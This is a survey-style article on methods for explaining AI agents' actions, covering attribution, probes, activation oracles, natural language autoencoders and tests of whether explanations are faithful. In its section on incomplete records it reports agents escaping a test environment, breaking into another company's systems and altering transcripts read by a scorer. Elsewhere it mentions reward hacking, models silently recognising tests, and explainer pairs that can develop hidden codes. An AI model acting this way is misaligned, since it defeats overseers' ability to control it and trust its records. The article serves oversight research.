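| Sensor message: "Battery at 12 per cent. Wheels normal." | 0.60 | 1.61 |
| Depot message: "Right-hand charger is free." | 0.66 | 0.10 |
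| The model's own reasoning: "I should recharge first." | 0.99 | 0.41 |

The sensor message has the largest gain, so the second stage examines its sentences. Qian and colleagues add two quantities for each sentence. One is how far the log-probability drops when they remove the sentence, and the other is how well it holds up when the model reads only that sentence. The log-probability for the full text appears in both with opposite signs, so it cancels and leaves

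score(s) = log p(a | s alone) − log p(a | everything up to this point except s)

Suppose the model turns right with probability 0.30 when given only the battery sentence, and 0.12 without it. The sentence scores log(0.30/0.12) = 0.92. If the probabilities for "Wheels normal" are 0.05 and 0.60, it scores log(0.05/0.60) = −2.48, so the battery sentence ranks first.

The method can explain runs that contain no errors, where a tool that looks for errors would find nothing. In one test, a financial assistant had instructions to favour extreme frugality. A user ignored its advice, bought an expensive laptop and reported that it had helped them earn $800. The assistant later recommended a $1,000 chair. The user's report was the highest-scoring component, and its highest-scoring sentence was the one about the $800.

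Across eight runs, all five human annotators had marked the top-ranked sentence as important 94 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for a simpler method that only removes sentences. The test was small, and it measures agreement with the annotators, who were judging which sentences had probably mattered and could be wrong about the model.

In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test of the first stage. They annotated one main cause in each of 1,351 runs, then compared the likelihood gain with leave-one-out, which removes one component at a time from the complete history. The table shows how often each method ranked the annotated cause first.

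| What the agent did | Likelihood gain | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out the user's task | 62% | 37% |
| Took an unsafe action | 34% | 54% |
| Refused an unsafe request | 15% | 70% |
| All runs | 37% | 54% |

Neither method is best in every case. Leave-one-out probably does well on refusals because removing a harmful request leaves the agent with nothing to refuse. Both methods are less accurate when the cause comes earlier in the run. For unsafe actions, leave-one-out found 85 per cent of causes that came immediately before the action but only 37 per cent of earlier ones. Some of these errors may be reasonable answers, because language models helped to write the annotations and Chen and colleagues accept that some runs have other plausible explanations.

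Causes that duplicate each other are a particular problem. Suppose the robot's low battery and a recall order from the depot would each have been enough to make it turn right. The likelihood gain gives most of the credit to whichever came first in the model's input. Leave-one-out gives little credit to either, because the other remains when one is removed. An engineer could find both by removing them together, but a run with 40 components has 780 pairs, and each pair needs another pass through the model.

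### Asking about one aspect of an action

A single action can have several explanations. When the booking agent reserves a room, the price limit may come from the traveller's request, the card number from a stored profile, and the decision to book at all from company policy. A method that returns only the most influential component cannot explain each of these separately.

Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, therefore make the auditor's question part of the input. If the question is where the agent got the date, the method works roughly as follows:

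1. A template turns the question into an alternative action, such as booking a room without settling on 3 May.
2. A small language model reads the history and a choice between the real action and the alternative. It does this twice, with the options' labels swapped, so that the order does not decide the result.
3. One backward pass through the network measures how sensitive the model's preference is to each token in the history.
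4. Software multiplies each token's sensitivity by exp(R/τ), where R is the token's similarity to the question and τ controls how much that similarity counts.
5. It adds up the scores within each step of the history and divides by the square root of the number of tokens, so that long steps do not win on length alone.

This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, compared with about 41 to 64 forward passes for the methods that remove or add text. It also doesn't need the agent's own model, which is useful when a company offers that model only through an online interface.

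Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,396 questions about agents' actions and evaluated the full system on 1,041 of them. Three small models, with a fourth to settle disagreements, found the annotated source 64.5 per cent of the time, compared with 60.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the large models they prompted directly. Newer large models may do better. When the researchers asked about a different aspect of the same action, the method tended to rank that aspect's source highly instead, which shows that it responded to the question.

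Liu and colleagues distinguish the basis for an action in the visible history from its cause inside the agent's model. Some of the small stand-in models they tested ranked the sources better than the agent's own model did. That makes stand-ins practical, but it also suggests that the benchmark measures how well a model finds text that would justify an action, whether or not that text caused it. An auditor needs that text to know which policy covered a booking, but an engineer who suspects that the agent ignored the policy has to test the agent's own model.

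### Locating faults

*From Features to Actions* examines whether older attribution methods, designed for single predictions, can diagnose failures in long runs. The researchers gave GPT-5 traces from an airline customer-service benchmark, and it marked whether each run broke each of six rules, such as choosing a suitable tool or tracking the state of the booking. They then trained a simple model to predict success from these marks and used SHAP to rank them by influence.

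SHAP ranked keeping to the user's intent first and state tracking second. This ranking shows what tends to accompany failure across many runs, but not where a particular run went wrong. The paper concludes that attribution methods cannot reliably diagnose such failures. Its experiment is too indirect to establish that, because SHAP explained a model of GPT-5's marks rather than the agent. Work by Qian and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues shows that attribution can identify individual steps when applied to the trace itself.

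The marks were informative without SHAP. State-tracking errors appeared in 53 per cent of failed runs and 19 per cent of successful ones. Runs with such an error succeeded 37.5 per cent of the time, compared with 73.5 per cent for runs without one. These percentages correspond to 19 failures and 31 successes, but the paper elsewhere reports 22 and 28, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. Mistakes in using tools were more common in successful runs, perhaps because agents often recovered from them.

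State-tracking errors are hard to locate because the damage shows up late. If the booking agent confuses 3 May with 5 March at step 4, the first error message may not appear until step 20. The benchmark Who&When tests this kind of diagnosis on failed runs by teams of agents. An explainer has to name the agent responsible and the exact step where it made the decisive mistake. Liu and colleagues compare their method with published results for GPT-4o:

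| Explainer | Correct step, algorithm-generated examples | Correct step, hand-crafted examples |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, best prompting method for each set | 16.6% | 8.8% |
| Liu and colleagues | 23.8% | 15.5% |

On the first set, Liu and colleagues' method beat random guessing by less than five points. GPT-4o did worse than guessing, though it named the right agent about half the time. It is a 2024 model and a poor guide to what current models can do, so the improvement over it is less impressive than it looks. On ATBench, which asks for the source of a safety risk, the method was right 39.4 per cent of the time, compared with about 34 per cent for the best general-purpose model and about 47 per cent for a small model trained for the benchmark. At these rates, the output can give an engineer a list of places to look first, but it is not reliable enough to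 accept as a diagnosis.

### Reading internal activity

Traces may become less informative as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If the robot's model compares 12 with 15 without writing anything, attribution can show that the battery reading mattered but not that the model made the comparison.

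Someone with the model's weights can examine its activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model processes and generates text. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on examples with and without a particular feature to recognise that feature from activations. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect an internal signal accompanying reward hacking and need little enough compute to run while agents work. A probe can flag reward hacking even if the agent writes nothing suspicious, but it cannot show why the agent took the shortcut.

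Other tools identify features (patterns of internal activity), which researchers often find by training a separate network. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) instead uses individual neurons, which need no further training. The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in a model through extra training.

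A third tool, the Jacobian lens, shows which words the activity in a model's middle layers would tend to make it produce. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present preliminary work on a version that more reliably shows the intermediate ideas a model uses in its reasoning. For the robot, such a lens might show "insufficient" before the model writes its command.

An idea can be represented inside the model without affecting the action, so researchers test its effect by intervening. An engineer could find the feature for "low battery", suppress it while the model reads the same prompt, and check whether the probability of `turn_right` falls. If it does, the feature contributed to the turn. If nothing changes, the feature may have been irrelevant, or the model may have reached the same decision another way. A large intervention can also put the network into a state that never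 occurs in normal use, much as blurring a game screen does.

### Turning internal activity into text

Features and probes require someone to decide what to look for. Newer tools produce ordinary sentences. An activation oracle, for example, is a language model that takes another model's activations and a question, such as "What is this model about to do?"

The answers include no measure of confidence. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles on models that had learned a secret word in separate training but never output it. The oracles were most accurate when the researchers listed possible words and had the oracle score each one. An engineer could do the same with "battery", "depot message" and "traffic", but the list has to include the real cause. A negative answer is also weak evidence. *When Activation Oracles Learn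 Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that can fail to report particular concepts even when the activations contain them.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the need for a question. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

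1. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a text description z.
2. The reconstructor reads only z and produces a new activation ĥ.
3. Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h.

The idea is that if another model can rebuild an activation from a description, the description must contain a lot of information about the activation. Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where Claude appeared to believe it was being tested but did not write this down. The researchers supported these findings with other methods.

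Good reconstruction does not guarantee true descriptions, because the two models can develop a code. If the verbaliser always wrote "the sky is purple" for a low battery, the reconstructor could learn what that meant. An experiment on the Alignment Forum, *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, produced something close to this. The researchers started an autoencoder on implausible descriptions and then trained it as usual. It reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal one, although 99.3 per cent of its statements were implausible. In practice, developers start with plausible descriptions, which avoids obvious nonsense but makes the remaining errors harder to spot. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the original autoencoders also made claims about the text the model had read that could be checked and were false, and that the rate of these errors did not fall with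 training.

The explaining model can also supply reasons from its own knowledge, such as that a robot heading for a charger wants to avoid running out of charge. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that this is especially hard to rule out when the verbaliser starts as a copy of the model it explains, because both make the same assumptions. A simple check is to give the verbaliser activations from an unrelated run. If it still gives the same reason, the explanation did not come from the robot's decision.

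*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) makes the process easier to inspect by splitting it in two. One model reconstructs the source text from an activation, and a separate model answers questions using only that reconstruction. An engineer can compare the reconstruction with the text the robot's model read, and see whether an error arose in the reconstruction or in the answer. This works best for information that came from the prompt. It helps less with a preference the model learned in training, because the engineer has no original text to compare with the reconstruction.

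Lindsey reports that Anthropic's team has found it difficult to describe completely how a model works, and has shifted towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Translating internal activity into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on it. But the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. They are currently more useful for suggesting causes of an agent's behaviour that nobody had thought of than for confirming them.

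### Incomplete records and closed models

Two investigations in 2026 show how much the explanation of an agent depends on what investigators can obtain. In July, agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Henry's *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026), outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, but they could not question the main model involved or examine its activations.

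The transcripts were not entirely trustworthy either. The agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete them because they believed a scorer would read them. METR found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful alterations. These were all small, but METR could not rule out that it had missed better ones. A trace report or an attribution method would have treated the altered text as part of the record.

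Transcripts can still be valuable when somebody reads them in time. OpenAI says its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but that monitoring was not running then.

The second investigation had the opposite problem, an enormous number of records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. An initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Simple filters for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. At this scale, another AI system usually has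 to find the relevant runs before an explainer can work on them.

Outsiders can partly make up for lacking access to a closed model's internals by running attribution on an open model, as Liu and colleagues do. This does not replace internal evidence about the closed model, because the activations come from a different model. Without the kind of access that Casper and colleagues propose for auditors, outsiders have to rely on the developer's own analysis.

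Records that the agent doesn't control can help check a trace. In the refundable room example, the hotel's booking system would show what terms applied when the agent made the reservation, regardless of what the agent wrote about them.

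## Testing whether an explanation is true and useful

A plausible explanation may be false, and even a true one may not help the person who receives it. Leue and colleagues propose making correctness part of the definition of an explainable system, so a robot that usually explains itself wrongly would not count as explainable. The table lists five indirect tests in the order an engineer would usually run them, starting with the one that takes the fewest resources.

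| Test | What the tester does | What passing shows | What passing leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the record | Looks up each stated fact in the log | The facts were there when the agent acted | Whether they influenced the action |
| Fidelity | Compares a surrogate's actions with the agent's in new states | The surrogate imitates the agent in states like these | Whether it does so for the same reasons |
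| Intervention | Changes the stated cause and reruns the agent | The cause made a difference in this situation | How it did so, and what else mattered |
| Prediction | Has an observer predict new actions with and without the explanation | The explanation contains information about the agent's behaviour | Whether it describes the real process |
| Effect on decisions | Compares the decisions of people with and without the explanation | It helps these people with this task | Whether it is true |

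### Checking the record

If the robot reports that it turned right because its battery was at 12 per cent, the engineer can check whether the log shows that reading before the turn. The explanation about the van fails this check if the camera images show an empty pavement. *From Features to Actions* recommends comparing what an agent writes with its actions, tool results and changes of state to find any discrepancies. If a language-model robot writes that it checked whether the charger was free, but the log contains no such query, the engineer can reject that part of the explanation without running an experiment.

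The paper also suggests replaying runs with the same random seed and tools. If the robot turned in the original run but goes straight in the replay, the record probably lacks something that affected the turn, and an explanation that agrees with the record may lack it too.

Passing this test shows very little about causes, because the battery may have been low when the robot turned for another reason. It also doesn't show that the agent's conclusions are correct. Vineis and colleagues discard claims that do not point to a real entry in the trace, but they make clear that their method does not assess whether the agent's final answer is right.

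### Testing a copy on new states

A surrogate picks an action in every state it covers, so an engineer can compare its choices with the agent's in held-out states, which nobody used to build it:

fidelity = held-out states where both choose the same action ÷ all held-out states

The engineer should hold out whole trips rather than single moments. Two moments a second apart are nearly identical, so a surrogate built from one and tested on the other would look more accurate than it is.

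A surrogate can have high average fidelity and still fail in the states that need explaining. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 held-out states are on open pavement, where the robot goes straight, and 50 are at the junction with a low battery, where it turns right. A surrogate that always goes straight has a fidelity of 95 per cent but is wrong about every turn, so the engineer needs a separate figure for the junction. Even 100 per cent fidelity at the junction would leave the cause uncertain, because a rule based on the battery and one based on the clock may make the same predictions in all 50 states. A policy graph's reliability score cannot replace a test on held-out states, because it is calculated from the graph's own probabilities.

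### Changing the stated cause

If the low battery caused the turn, the robot should behave differently with a full one. An intervention test changes the stated cause, keeps everything else the same and reruns the agent, many times if its choices vary.

In an example from Karvonen and colleagues, the language model Gemma-3-27B had to explain code containing a function, `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 responses it gave the wrong range for `randomNum(10, 2)`, such as 2 to 9. The correct range is 2 to 11, because the function adds the second number to a random whole number below the first. The suspected cause was the parameter names, which suggest a range. When the investigating AI renamed them `a` and `b`, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. Each investigation ran 5 to 15 such experiments and cost about $1 to $2, so this test can be cheap when the tester can rerun the model.

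The test has to change only the factor that the explanation names. If the engineer deletes the robot's whole sensor message, the report on its wheels disappears along with the battery reading, and the loss of either could explain a change in behaviour. A negative result can also mislead if a second cause, such as a recall from the depot, would have produced the same turn, so the engineer has to remove that cause first.

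Testers can also look for causes that an explanation leaves out. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues) uses an editor that inserts reasons into an input until the model's prediction changes, and then checks whether the model's explanation reflects those reasons. Hint experiments on chains of thought use the same approach.

A model can propose the intervention itself. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten language models to make the smallest edit to a text that would change their own prediction about it. Larger models were substantially more likely to succeed. An engineer could ask the delivery robot what battery level would have made it go straight. If it answers "30 per cent" but still turns right at 30, it has described its own threshold wrongly.

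### Predicting new behaviour

If an explanation reveals how an agent makes decisions, it should help an observer predict what the agent will do in similar situations. The observer makes one set of predictions without the explanation and another with it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

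normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

In a constructed example, an observer correctly predicts 60 of 100 new actions by the robot without an explanation and 78 with one. The normalised gain is (78 − 60) ÷ (100 − 60) = 0.45, so the explanation removed 45 per cent of the errors. An observer who improved from 80 to 89 correct predictions would have the same gain. A gain of zero means that the explanation did not help, and a negative gain means that it misled the observer.

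Users can rate an explanation highly even when it does not help them predict what the agent will do. For example, customers might like a robot's explanation "I look after my battery so that I can serve you reliably", but they could not use it to predict whether the robot will recharge at 25 per cent.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied an early version of this test to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, and explained that people in Muslim-majority countries do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite. The researchers measured precision, the share of new questions on which a person's inference from the explanation matched the model's answer. Precision was about 80 per cent for yes-or-no questions, and explanations written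 before the answer were no more precise overall than those written afterwards. Precision had almost no correlation (0.012) with how plausible people found the explanation. The researchers did not measure how well people could predict the answers without an explanation, so the 80 per cent does not show how much the explanations helped.

Mayne and colleagues added that comparison and tested 18 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A typical question was whether a patient had heart disease, and the new case was usually another record from the same dataset that differed in one or two features. Five language models acted as observers and made predictions for 7,000 pairs of cases. Every model's explanations improved these predictions, with normalised gains from 11 to 37 per cent.

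Some explanations were badly misleading. In 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and cited a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

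### Self-explanations compared with another model's

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. This table shows the average gain for the three best models in each family:

| Family of the model being predicted | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
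| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Self-explanations did better in every family, but only by about two to four percentage points. Explanations from another model that had reached the same answer provided roughly nine-tenths of the gain, presumably because different models often give similar reasons for similar answers.

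Mayne and colleagues conclude that self-explanations contain information an outside observer cannot obtain. Their experiment doesn't quite establish this, because the model they used as the outside observer had not studied the one it stood in for. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the results of experiments on themselves and on each other, then asked them to predict whether particular edits to a prompt would change one model's behaviour. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The task required yes-or-no predictions instead of written explanations, and larger models may differ. But together the two studies suggest that a model's self-explanation is slightly better than one from an outsider that has not studied it, and that an outsider with enough evidence about the model may do as well.

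External tools can fail the prediction test too. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI observer a transcript and one of three tools that read a model's internal activity, including activation oracles and natural language autoencoders. None of the tools improved the observer's predictions over those it made from the transcript alone. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but hardly ever linked them. The autoencoder's outputs explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed behaviour. Such tools had helped in earlier tests, where researchers had trained unusual behaviour into a model and its traces stood out. An ordinary decision, such as turning right because the battery is low, may not leave traces that stand out.

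### Who is doing the predicting

The gain depends on the observer as well as the explanation. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, a normalised gain of about 0.05. That is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be chance. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, though seeing the question a second time may explain part of that rise.

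In the same study, explanations helped language models far more than they helped people. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for a weaker AI judge and 15 for a stronger one, averaged over explanations from three models. Results from AI observers, including those of Mayne and colleagues, may therefore overstate how much explanations help people. Stronger observers can also be easier to mislead. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write open-ended explanations of their own behaviour, the explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones with specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

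The choice of new cases matters just as much. Hong and Roth found that people's accuracy rose by six points when the new question added background facts, but fell by two on a set of questions written by GPT-3.5. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) points out that observers may also rely on general knowledge and ignore the explanation. Most people would guess that a robot recharges at 3 per cent and delivers at 95, so the engineer should test cases near the threshold.

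Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, asked people to identify the goal of a reinforcement learning agent playing Ms. Pac-Man, using one of four explanation methods. People did better than random guessing with only one of the methods. They were generally overconfident, and how well they thought they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, therefore urge researchers to measure what people can do with an explanation as well as what they think of it. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) argues that feelings still matter in practice, because a customer who feels unable to predict a robot may avoid it even if their predictions are good.

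### Whether people make better decisions

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, an attitude towards an agent, from reliance, which is what someone does, such as accepting the agent's advice. It notes that explanations can increase reliance without improving the decisions that people and AI make together.

Suppose a depot operator can override the robot's turns, and reviews 100 good turns and 100 bad ones. Without explanations, the operator accepts 90 of the good turns and rejects 40 of the bad ones, making 130 correct decisions. With explanations, the operator accepts 95 good turns but rejects only 25 bad ones, making 120 correct decisions. The operator now relies on the robot more but decides less well, so the explanations would wrongly appear successful in a study that measured only acceptance.

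In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) divided 125 people with some background in science into five groups. Each person judged an AI's answers to eight hard problems in maths, physics or chemistry. Half the answers were wrong, and participants could earn a bonus for correct judgements.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements |
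|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues' figures do not fully support their conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell the difference. People who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers but no more wrong ones, and they judged as accurately overall as those who saw both sides. Two-sided arguments are promising because people who saw them accepted wrong answers least often, but each group made only about 200 judgements, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

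People rated the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83 per cent of cases, even though a different model had written the argument afterwards. They rated the full reasoning helpful in 56.5 per cent of cases. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87 per cent of answers and judged 56 per cent correctly, compared with 67 per cent judged correctly when they did not find it helpful.

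Explanations can also make people neglect knowledge that the AI lacks. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 752 people decided which job candidates to hire. For each candidate, they made an initial decision, saw an AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. In the first 20 rounds, they had the same information as the AI. In the next 20, they also saw a personality rating for each candidate, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have it.

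| AI reasoning shown | Agreement with the AI, same information | Agreement when people knew more | Rise in accuracy from the extra information |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

People who saw the AI's reasoning agreed with the AI more often, even when they knew it lacked an important fact, and receiving that fact improved their accuracy less. This may be partly because they started out more accurate, since the reasoning slightly improved decisions in the first half. Still, the result suggests that if the depot operator knows the right-hand road is closed and the robot does not, a fluent explanation about the battery may make the operator less likely to intervene.

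*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites evidence that people take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people's trust in a chain of thought depended mainly on whether they agreed with its conclusion, even when the reasoning contained errors.

Explanations work better when they give people something to check. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that adding sources reduced people's reliance on a language model's wrong answers. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a summary of such research, explanations alone had increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while visible inconsistencies in wrong explanations helped people reject them. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), which studied people and AI answering questions together, found that explanations citing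 specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching of answers by 12 per cent. For the depot operator, "battery at 12 per cent, trip needs 15" with a link to both readings is therefore a better explanation than a paragraph on why the robot values reliability.

Making people more cautious is not enough. The same summary describes a 400-person trial of three ways to discourage overreliance, including a permanent disclaimer and highlighting of uncertain words. All three reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but they generally did not help people rely on the AI at the right times.

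### Why external and reflexive explainers fail different tests

An external explainer is relatively easy to check because the agent normally has no access to the explanation. When an engineer tests a policy graph against new trips, the graph's predictions do not influence the robot, so a match is independent evidence. But the predictions can match for the wrong reason. For example, a surrogate model may base its predictions on the time while the robot acts on its battery level. Tests of an external explainer should therefore include interventions, using cases that distinguish between the explanations that fit its data.

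A reflexive explainer such as a BDI robot, by contrast, passes the record test almost automatically, because it reads its explanation from its own record. Passing therefore reveals little, since anything missing from the record, such as a swerve by the collision-avoidance routine, will also be missing from the explanation. To test the explanation, the engineer has to change the goal or the routine and see what the robot does.

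With a language-model agent, the same model produces both the explanation and the behaviour that testers use to check it. If the robot has just written "I always recharge below 20 per cent" and the next test case appears in the same conversation, it may recharge because it has read that sentence. The test would then show that the robot can follow its explanation, not that the explanation was true of the earlier turn. Testers can avoid this by giving the robot each new case in a fresh context.

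Starting afresh does not help if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. Mayne and colleagues occasionally saw signs that a model had recognised a test. They also leave open whether a model that explains itself accurately when it has no reason to mislead would still do so when it has one. The safest evidence is behaviour from ordinary work, ideally recorded before anyone asked for an explanation, but such records rarely contain the exact case a tester needs.

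### When explainers disagree

Two explainers may give different reasons for an agent's turn without either being wrong. "The battery was low" and "it was going to the charger" answer different questions. Two attribution methods can rank the same causes differently because one adds information and the other removes it. The engineer should first check that both explainers address the same action, alternative and kind of question.

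If they still conflict, at least one explanation is false or incomplete, but we cannot tell which from the disagreement alone. A vote among explainers is unreliable because they may share a mistake. Three language models could all suggest the battery simply because that is what people expect of a robot. *From Features to Actions* reports that attribution methods ranked features consistently in a simple classification task, with a rank correlation of 0.86. This stability does not show that the rankings are correct, since a method can give the same wrong ranking every time.

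A disagreement is most useful for choosing the next experiment, because it points to cases in which the two explanations predict different actions. Suppose the robot blames its battery, while an external explainer blames a message from the depot. The original turn had both, so it cannot settle the matter. In a constructed test, the engineer runs each combination 50 times:

| Battery | Depot message | If only the battery matters | If only the message matters | Right turns observed |
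|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Present | Right | Right | 48 of 50 |
| Low | Absent | Right | Straight | 46 of 50 |
| Full | Present | Straight | Right | 9 of 50 |
| Full | Absent | Straight | Straight | 2 of 50 |

The second and third rows distinguish between the explanations. The robot nearly always turned right when its battery was low, even without the message, so its own account was mostly correct. The message may also have had a small effect when the battery was full, an effect that the robot's account left out.

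Observing the robot's behaviour can't settle some disagreements about its goals because, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, opposite goals can produce identical behaviour. The engineer then needs evidence about how the developers built and trained the robot.

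## Choosing an approach and combining the two

An explainer cannot answer a question without the information the answer depends on, however carefully someone tests the result. The choice of approach therefore starts with the type of agent, the question and the available access.

### Which approach can answer which question

The table shows in brackets the lowest grade of access that usually suffices. "Simulator" includes rerunning a language model on an edited prompt, and "in part" marks answers that rest on assumptions or cover only some cases. No experiment has compared all these combinations, so the entries are judgements based on studies of each type of agent.

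| Agent | Which inputs mattered? | What was the action for? | Why not the alternative? | Why this priority? | Why did it believe that? | What will it do next? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDI agent or planner | Both (records) | Both (records) | Both (records and code) | External (design documents) | Both (records) | Both (records) |
| Reinforcement learning agent with an opaque network | External (simulator or weights) | External, in part (actions and states) | External (simulator) | Neither | External, in part (records) | External (actions and states) |
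| Language-model agent | External (simulator) | Both, in part (records) | External, in part (simulator) | Neither, unless the instructions state it | Both (records) | Both (records) |
| Hybrid with BDI control and learned perception | Both (records) | Both (records) | Both (records and code) | External (design documents) | External, in part (weights) | Both (records) |

No question in the table needs a reflexive explainer. An outside program with a BDI robot's records and plans can look up anything the robot can look up about itself. Language models seem to be at most a slight exception, since Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations were only slightly more useful for predicting its behavior than another model's. The main advantage of a reflexive explainer is that it already has access to the agent's internals, while an external explainer has to obtain it.

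A BDI robot can report that it put recharging ahead of the parcel, but the reason for that ranking, if anyone recorded it, is usually in a design document. For the reinforcement learning agent, the design documents give the reward but may not explain the agent's priorities, because training can produce priorities the developers did not expect. The simulated spacecraft, for example, landed mainly to collect small bonuses. If the developers split the reward into parts, both external and reflexive approaches can at least report which part outweighed the others.

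The language-model agent has its whole prompt available but cannot reliably report which parts affected its output. An outsider can find out whether a message had an effect by removing it and rerunning the model, without relying on the model's account.

Predicting an agent's next action takes little access, even when the agent is opaque, because past behaviour is often a good guide in familiar situations. Explaining why an agent won't do something can take more access. If a customer asks why a robot won't deliver within the hour, there is no past decision to look up, so an external explainer can't just read the logs. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* proposes a "dry run", in which the explainer triggers the BDI agent's reasoning about the requested goal to find what blocks it. Developers would probably have to modify the agent to allow this.

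Questions about alternatives are also hard to answer. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) lists nine ways researchers have represented a robot's knowledge in order to explain it. It places six at the level of questions such as what the robot is going to do, how and why, and only three at the level of "Why did I do this instead of that?" One of the three uses linear model trees, a kind of readable surrogate, to give counterfactual explanations of opaque models in real time.

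### Drawbacks by cause

| Cause | External explainer | Reflexive explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Has to infer whatever the agent's owner does not share | Has its own records, but may lack the designers' reasons or be unable to read its own weights |
| Design cost | Someone must choose predicates, guess goals or build a simulator, though this can wait until after deployment | High for a BDI agent, and mostly due before deployment; low for a language model |
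| Generality across agents | Policy graphs suit any agent with observable states and actions; tools that read internals are more specific | Only agents that store reasons or can generate language |
| Vocabulary | Limited to the explainer's predicates and suggested goals | Limited to the designer's labels, or shaped by the human writing a model learned from |
| Independence from the agent | Can use evidence the agent does not control | The same fault can affect the action and the account of it |
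| Cost at run time | From one lookup to hundreds of reruns | Usually one lookup or one more reply |
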